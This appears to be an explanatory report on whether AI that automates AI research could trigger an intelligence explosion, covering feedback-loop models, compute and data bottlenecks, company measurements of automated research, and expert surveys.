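Growth could transform the world without approaching a singularity. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. If "a few" means four, progress would have to be 25 times faster, but it would not have to keep accelerating.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

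The forecasts above mostly concern AI that can do all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the present mixture of people and AI could already sustain an acceleration without more staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{return to research} \times \frac{\text{gain in research}}{\text{gain in capability}} \times \frac{\text{gain in capability}}{\text{gain in efficiency}} > 1$$

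They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The return to research is about 1, as before. From the relationship between computing power and scores, they estimate the last quantity at about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. The loop is then strong enough if each extra point makes research more than about 15% more productive, since $1/6.5 \approx 0.15$.

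Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when coding agents were new. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough". A gain of 15% per point would have required roughly a tenfold increase in productivity.

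The conclusion depends on the same uncertain estimate of software progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and 9% would exceed it. But the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers that they cite, would be only about 4% a point. Their conclusion therefore holds unless software progress and the gain are both at the high end of these estimates.

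It may not hold for long, though. The average covers a period in which coding agents went from nearly useless to very useful, so the latest points have probably helped research more than the first ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### One trip round the loop takes time

Models like these treat improvement as continuous, as if each slightly better AI system immediately began work on its successor. In reality, someone has to test each new idea, train the next system and put it to use. Ord calls the length of one self-improvement cycle the generation time, and he argues that the usual models reach a singularity too easily because they leave it out.

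His analogy is a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the room, although the rise seems smooth. AI progress also has steps, and some of them last for months or years.

Suppose each generation increases capability by the square of its current level. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million over five generations. The continuous version of this equation reaches a singularity, but the stepwise version never does if every generation takes the same time, because only finitely many generations fit in before any date and each adds a finite amount.

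To reach a singularity, the steps have to get shorter. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985, in which AI takes over the research that makes computers faster:

1. The first doubling of computer speed takes 2 years.
2. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year.
3. They run twice as fast again, so the third doubling takes 0.5 years.
4. This continues, and the total time is $2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 4$ years.

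Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years. This is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If successive generations took 1 year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total would grow without limit, so infinitely many generations would not fit into any finite time.

Ord proves that growth reaches a vertical asymptote exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound. Larger improvements in each generation can't produce an asymptote if the total time is infinite, but even adding the same small amount each time is enough if it is finite.

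He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but this probably won't improve the system much unless the underlying model changes too. Developing a better training method takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

If Solomonoff's doublings could never take less than three months, computers would be 16 times faster after 3.75 years and would then double in speed every three months. Growth would then be exponential, with no singularity, but speed would still increase 16-fold every year.

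A minimum generation time leads Ord to suggest that an explosion might go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at roughly the pace they can manage.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so growth becomes super-exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth continues as a much faster exponential.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

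How far capability rises before levelling off matters as much as how fast it rises. It might level off because no mind could do much better, but Ord thinks it could also level off much earlier, for example because neural networks are a poor design or because nobody has the right training data. A very fast loop could then end only modestly above human level.

Ord's correction makes a singularity less likely, but AI progress could still be fast. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never increased again, each year would still bring a decade of progress. In his first example, even if every step took a fixed six months, capability would grow three-million-fold in two and a half years, which would also be alarming.

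He also doubts that anyone could recognise a coming singularity from a few years of data. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be super-exponential, but continuing that pattern would never produce a vertical asymptote. Whether a loop explodes depends on returns and generation times that the data don't cover. This limits what anyone can infer from tests like the one by Cunningham and colleagues, who accept that acceleration at one time might not last.

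### A threshold that isn't a level of intelligence

Good's loop begins when a machine surpasses every human designer, so it seems natural to look for a level of intelligence at which an explosion starts. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that there may be no such level. He borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, where the reproduction number is how many people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The equivalent for AI research is

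$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise future research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that benefit that gets through testing, training and deployment into the next system, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ is above 1, each small gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle.

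Each of these depends on more than the AI system. Suppose two laboratories have identical models that each propose a thousand good experiments a day. One laboratory can run ten and the other nine hundred. The second could be above the threshold while the first is well below it. A laboratory could also cross the threshold by improving its testing, without a more intelligent model.

Hiring more people or spending more money can speed up progress without moving a laboratory across the threshold. In Burtsev's basic model, faster research brings the gains sooner but also uses up the easier ideas sooner. So rapid progress doesn't show that a loop is sustaining itself, and progress in a self-sustaining loop may look ordinary at first.

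Burtsev's model also includes a delay before each gain leads to better research. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the effect of a small gain takes at least about ten months to double, however fast the laboratory works. The limit comes from waiting for the next system, as in Ord's account.

He simulated several strengths of feedback, with AGI halfway to the limits of the current research paradigm and superintelligence 80% of the way there.

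| Scenario | Strength of feedback ($a$) | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Always below the threshold | 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Slightly above it for a time | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Well above it for a time | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Far above it for a time | 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

The feedback shortens the interval between AGI and superintelligence much more than the wait for AGI. The weakest feedback brings AGI forward by less than three years but superintelligence by about 22 years. In the third scenario, the reproduction number falls back below 1 well before AGI, yet the interval is still only a sixth as long as it would have been without feedback. The passage can therefore be quick even if the feedback loop isn't self-sustaining when AI reaches the human level.

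Burtsev says the scenarios are not forecasts, and the table would look very different with other assumptions. The 72 years without feedback, for example, depend mostly on where he placed superintelligence. The same equation would give 12 years if superintelligence were 60% of the way to the limit, and 192 years if it were 90% of the way. Nobody knows how to place real AI systems on this scale, so the comparisons between scenarios are more useful than the dates.

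Laboratories might also cross the threshold together even if none could alone. Suppose that each gain at one laboratory leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large there and another 0.4 times as large at a rival that copies it, and that the rival's gains have the same effects in return. Each laboratory alone would have a reproduction number of 0.7, too low to sustain the process, but together they would have a reproduction number of 1.1.

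In another set of Burtsev's simulations, laboratories that shared a lot went from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years and secretive ones in 6.1, even though the sharing laboratories put in 20% less effort. A regulator who checked each laboratory separately could miss the threshold.

### Can more thinking replace more computers?

The standard model includes only labour, but AI researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. The explosion Davidson and Eth describe happens without new chips, so it depends on whether better thinking can make up for a fixed number of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if one input can largely replace another and below 1 if each is of little use without the other.

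Suppose that labour and computing power matter equally to begin with, and that labour then grows 10,000-fold while computing power stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, total research effort grows about 2,550-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it less than doubles, however much labour grows, because AI researchers would have far more ideas than they had the computing power to test.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If the laboratories responded by using far more computing power per employee, this suggests that computing power can substitute for labour.

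Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, which is easily high enough to allow an explosion. But the most advanced models have grown, so an experiment at a realistic scale now needs more computing power. When they counted how many such experiments a laboratory could run, they got an estimate of −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

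Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They rest on 27 observations, one for each laboratory in each year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power that year for final training runs, and the rest mainly for experiments. If so, the assumed ratio of research to training was too low by a factor of about 27 even for OpenAI.

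Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles, the expense of experiments and the months it takes to train a new system from scratch. They think there may be ways around both, since better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, better algorithms don't help with experiments, because they make the final training run more powerful in the same proportion. Researchers still can't run any more experiments large enough to resemble it.

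The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn about a large system from a small experiment. If AI systems that do research became much better than people at predicting the behaviour of a large model from tests on small ones, the shortage of large experiments would matter less. But some ideas probably work only at full scale, and no one can identify all of them in advance.

### Other bottlenecks

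Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they are useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, improving algorithms beyond what the available computing power can support brings no benefit. AI researchers might then discover how to build a superintelligence years before anyone had enough chips to train it.

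Burtsev supposes, as an example, that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI. If laboratories had just enough for AGI and their capacity grew by about 28% a year, as he assumes, they would need more than 18 years to have enough for superintelligence, even with perfect software. Computing capacity has recently grown much faster, at about 3.3-fold a year according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, a 100-fold increase takes less than four years. But this growth requires electricity, money and permission to build, and local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

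Limits on training data may also slow software progress, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Some researchers think that most improvements in algorithms are really improvements in data, such as better filtering of web pages or better exercises for a model to practise on. AI could probably write programming exercises very quickly, but it could not so easily produce ten years of results from a new cancer treatment.

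A loop can also stall because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose that training a system involves two steps, each of which uses half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that step to zero, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to help with the part that is limiting progress.

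In the standard model, $\lambda$ also stays the same however many researchers there are, so if doubling a team of 100 speeds up its work by 40%, doubling a team of 100 million must do the same. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because a project can use more researchers only if it has more separate tasks for them to do. The paper still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. But past estimates of $\lambda$ come from human research communities, so they are poor evidence about what happens with a million times as many researchers.

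### More researchers or better ones

Extra copies of an AI may not substitute for ability at all. The simplest models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) rejects this as implausible. It distinguishes an AI's capability (the share of research tasks it can do) from its efficiency (how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power).

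If AI can do 60% of the tasks, making it a thousand times more efficient lets it do a thousand times as much of that work, but people still have to do the other 40%. Jones (2025), a Northwestern University economist (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation), similarly finds that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

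This weakens the case for an explosion before AI can do all the research. It could strengthen the case afterwards, because laboratories could both run more AI researchers and make each one more able. But nobody has a good estimate of how much harder it is to make an AI researcher more able than to make it cheaper to run, and past gains in efficiency aren't enough to produce one.

### How long would the growth have to last?

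The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that AI could get far beyond the human level in this way only if very fast growth continued for a long time, even as ideas got harder to find, and bottlenecks and physical limits got closer. He adds that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth, as in the case with an exponent of 1.2, "a strong assumption". They expect growth in any finite system to slow down far short of a singularity.

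Ord would agree about the slowdown. But the passage can be quick without a vertical asymptote, and how long the growth has to last depends on how big an increase superintelligence requires. The three cases at the start of this section give fairly similar times for a small increase and very different times for a large one.

| Exponent | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a billionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
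| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 1.0 | 6.9 years | 20.7 years |
| 0.8 | 14.9 years | 310 years |

A thousandfold gain would turn 300 expert-level copies into 300,000, enough to do a research field's ten years of work in one. If that amounts to superintelligence, Thorstad's objection is much weaker, because even slowing growth would get there in about 15 years without any new chips. If superintelligence requires much deeper minds, and each step in depth is many times harder than the one before, the gain needed might be closer to a billionfold. An exponent slightly below 1 would then leave AI between the human level and superintelligence for centuries, unless more computing power or a new kind of algorithm sped up progress.

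## What is observed when AI does AI research

Every model of an intelligence explosion depends on how much AI contributes to building better AI. Until recently it contributed hardly anything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote only a few percent of the code Anthropic added to its systems before February 2025, but more than 80% by May 2026. Research involves much more than writing code, so Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to measure AI's contribution to the other parts too. Outsiders have measured less because they rarely have access to the companies' records.

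### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its own research. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the whole task without a human. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By then over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

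To produce these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal messages and documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

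Claude models assessed Claude's contribution, so the index is too high if they overrated it. The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a small improvement in Claude could have raised all of them to that level. A task that Claude leads also still needs a supervisor, so leading 26% of the work doesn't save 26% of the staff's time.

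OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reports that before June 2026 the company's agents ran for less time than the people in its research organisation worked, but that by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

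OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for this, since an intern works under direction. But if agents usually need help with a day's work, they probably can't do several days' work alone very often. Agents also did very little of the high-level planning.

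In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam sees a flat trend in a chart of how OpenAI's models perform on real research tasks. Performance on those tasks could be flat even if agents succeed more often in daily use, because researchers choose what to delegate and learn which requests work.

### Research with a score

AI systems do best at research when someone has fixed the goal and a program can score the result. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

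The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so laboratories can't expect to train their own models 52 times as fast. Anthropic therefore recommends comparing the models with each other and with the person. The comparison with the person is also limited, because someone given several weeks might achieve far more than a fourfold gain. The test shows that Claude has become extremely good at a kind of work that matters in AI research, but not how much of the research that work makes up.

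In another of Anthropic's experiments, a group of Claude agents had more freedom. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared what they found while working on how to train a strong model when the only available supervisor is a weaker one. If a strong model got 60% of answers right with a weak supervisor and 80% when trained on correct answers, for example, the gap to close would be 20 points. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the actual gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

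The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as the two researchers would in an ordinary week. The method the agents found didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, where it would have to work to speed up AI progress.

### Research without a score

Many research questions don't come with scoring rules. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two of these, using a method they call shadow evaluation:

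1. Researchers who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made it public supplied a central question from it. They gave no hints about which approaches were promising.
2. An agent received the question, six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips for experiments, a computer and access to the web. Its task was to write a paper good enough for a top conference.
3. The agent could delegate work to other agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers. One reviewer saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.
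4. An author of the original paper graded the result like a conference submission, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

Because the original findings weren't public, the agents could not look them up or have learned them in training. The graders had also spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the answers in more depth than an ordinary reviewer with a few hours.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect systematic changes in the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. People stepped in three times, to fix a software bug, extend the five-day deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

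The agents could do the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faults on the rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven team collaborators who answered a question beforehand about how the agents would do, nine had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the graders gave the papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors' first ideas, but gave up on them too quickly. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches, ruled them all out within 14 hours from small experiments, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

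The AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, where a person might have started again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's software. The model had the opposite budget problem, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, but it also ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. So the failures weren't limited to Claude or to one piece of software.

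Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the AI reviewers, who had no paper of their own to defend, raised many of the same objections as the human graders, such as the use of hand-picked examples.

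A bigger weakness is that no human researcher tried to answer the same questions in six days. The original researchers took months, and a good doctoral student might also have failed to write a publishable paper in a week. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents didn't use all the time they had. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. The results describe the leading agents of mid-2026 and may soon be out of date, as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later.

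### Can AI judge what to try next?

Both agents went wrong when deciding whether to persist with an idea or drop it. Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement directly. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed various models only what had happened before the detour and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher or the model had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

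These are moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the choices were easier to beat. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models did better in only about 20% of them. If good and bad choices were equally common, a model with these scores would beat the researcher about 42% of the time. The improvement since November is better evidence than the comparison with people, though it still relies on Claude as the judge.

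Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even without good judgement about what to study. It says most advances come from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas that change the field come years apart. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended. If most of it is improving scores on metrics that someone else has chosen, the failures in their study matter less.

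### Why automating most of the work may not make it much faster

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work instantaneous but leaves the other 20 unchanged. The project now takes 20 days, so it is five times as fast. Further improvements to the part AI does can't make the project any faster, because that part already takes no time.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

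$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Doing one task much faster can have little effect on a laboratory's overall speed if that task is a small part of its work. Suppose that making training code run faster is 5% of the work. If AI did this part 3 times as fast, the laboratory would speed up by about 3.4%, and if AI did it 52 times as fast, by about 5.2%.

The share of the work that AI can do matters much more, especially towards the end.

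| Share of the work that AI makes instantaneous | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold |
| 80% | 5-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold |

Raising the automated share of the work from 26% to 50% makes a project about 1.5 times as fast, whereas raising it from 90% to 99% makes it ten times as fast. So a laboratory could automate research steadily for years with only modest gains, then accelerate sharply as it automated the last few tasks. Modest gains today are therefore weak evidence against a fast transition later.

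The remaining human work can grow, although the table assumes that it stays the same. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code. A later Anthropic study found that by August 2026, interactive agents were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that these agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week, according to a Russian report on the study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

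A shortage of computing power can also hold research back. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons, and in the training runs it analysed, the computing power used for models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Increased work on other models quickly offset about 85% of the drop, so researchers evidently had more experiments in mind than they had the computing power to run. Experiments per researcher did reach a record at OpenAI that month, but the company had also acquired far more computing power since 2025.

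AI's share of the work can rise without speeding up anything that people were already doing. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a type of error at Anthropic. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years, and nobody would have spent that long on it. If a team does 100 tasks a month and agents add 300 that it would otherwise have skipped, AI does 75% of the team's work, but the original 100 tasks take as long as before. The extra tasks could contribute anything from a lot to almost nothing to progress.

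### Has progress sped up?

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Like Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic suspects that this is an overestimate. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) recommended larger surveys with better-framed questions and more finely graded answers. It also urged the company to report other evidence that might reveal a change sooner.

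For the reasons above, making individual employees faster doesn't necessarily speed up the laboratory as a whole. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

METR has since made its own estimate, which Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* describes. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Using Anthropic's index of test results, METR calculated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR found that growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research.

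This is more consistent with Anthropic's earlier finding than it might seem. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. By Amdahl's law, that is the same gain as making 42% of the work instantaneous. In informal polls in October, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. They may have overestimated the speedup, or it may have applied to only part of the research.

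METR's estimate is the most direct measurement of the loop so far, but outsiders can't check it properly. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic's index, like Epoch's, favours tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the general improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace plausible.

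Even a reliable figure of 1.9 wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself, since AI could double the pace once without increasing it further. METR would need to repeat the measurement to find out. If the pace rose from 1.9 times the old one to 4 times and then 8 times, without faster growth in computing power or staff, feedback would be the obvious explanation. Most of the gain so far seems to come from AI that assists researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work could soon matter more.

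### Sixty years without an explosion

The sceptical case was simpler a year earlier. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that nobody had observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one. No system had achieved open-ended self-improvement without human help, and experiments that attempted this had produced modest gains for one or two cycles before levelling off. People had come up with every major new architecture from 2023 to 2025, and progress had followed smooth trends without starting to accelerate.

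Later results have made the claim about acceleration out of date. Epoch's index had already been rising faster since 2024, and METR now attributes part of a further speed-up to AI. El Louadi's graph could not have shown such a change, because he calculated the line from the growth in computing power and an established relationship between computing power and performance, rather than plotting test results. He describes its straight path as "a direct mathematical consequence" of those trends, so it would have stayed straight whatever AI contributed.

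His other graph compares rising research spending, from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, with shrinking gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The annual gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the maximum score is 100, so there is less left to gain as scores rise. A model that halved its errors every year would go from 50 to 75 to 87.5 points, and its annual gain would halve even though its errors fell by the same proportion each year. Rising spending doesn't rule out an explosion either, because the standard model allows one even while ideas get harder to find.

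El Louadi also quotes a review which concluded that people control the important choices "at every stage". Part of that conclusion is now out of date, because the agents in Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors designed all their own experiments. People still chose the problem and decided what counted as success. People also made those choices for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that Kirgis and colleagues mention, in which coding agents rewrite their own code. It keeps versions according to their scores on existing tests, and parts of its search process are fixed.

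His central claim still holds. Anthropic says it has not reached full recursive self-improvement, and its index contains no research task that Claude does entirely alone. Neither company's measurements include a major new architecture that an AI system invented.

However, the sixty years are weaker evidence than they sound. Nobody has yet built the machine that Good's argument starts from. For most of that time, computers could not do AI research at all. Agents that can run experiments for days have existed only since about 2025, so a loop that needs them has had only a year or two to appear.

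## What researchers and forecasters expect

Expectations about how fast the loop will run still rest largely on judgement. Several groups have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters for theirs.

### Interviews about the loop

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviewers found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. These methods favour people already interested in AI that does research. One interviewee, a doctoral student, doubted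 that most AI researchers even think about the problem.

Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described much the same path, in which AI gets very good at programming, then takes over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research projects alone. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, many of them from people who accepted recursive self-improvement.

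Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought validation was the real difficulty, since AI can easily produce thousands of ideas but someone has to pick out the good ones. A doctoral student added that a few ideas matter far more than the rest, whereas machine learning models tend to learn what is typical. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested the following year were much better at engineering than at choosing ideas, which fits the expectation that ideas will be harder to automate.

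Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs, although one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a doctoral student's work. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject, and one said colleagues had seen earlier objections prove false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and where people remember decades of broken promises about AI. One said anyone who raised the idea risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

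People who believe in rapid progress also tend to leave universities for the companies, which would widen the divide even if nobody changed their mind. Because each group was so small, the study is better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how many hold each view.

### How soon after the human level?

AI Impacts has surveyed much larger groups about this. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when machines can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much higher standard than AGI because it includes physical work and allows no exceptions.

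AI Impacts gave each participant one of three questions about rapid progress. Two of them asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrived.

| Outcome | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |

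The median researcher thought machines were unlikely to move quickly from human-level to vastly better intelligence, but expected them to do so within thirty years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, objects that the 10% estimate for a quick transition makes no sense. He argues that a machine able to do everything better than people, with a completely different design, would be vastly better from the start.

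The wording of the question supports him, because a machine that was "vastly cheaper" would also count. If the cost of AI workloads falls by a factor of about four each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a machine that cost as much as a worker at first would cost a sixteenth as much two years later. Robots would probably get cheaper more slowly, and "all professions" includes physical jobs such as plumbing, but 10% still seems low.

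Respondents also gave a higher chance to dramatically faster progress than to vastly better machines, which is odd. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The answers could also be consistent if respondents expected progress to come from huge numbers of AI workers, each only slightly better than people, as in Ord's labour explosion.

The third question was about the explosion argument. In AI Impacts' version, once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers to a similar question asked in 2016.

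| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

Researchers' opinion on whether rapid acceleration would follow high-level machine intelligence hardly changed in seven years, and *2022 ai expert survey results* also puts the median answer at "about even chance". Over the same seven years, the date by which researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2047.

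All of these answers predate AI agents that could run experiments for days. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 22% thought AGI already existed and only 6% thought superintelligence did, so roughly one in six apparently believed that AI had reached AGI but not superintelligence.

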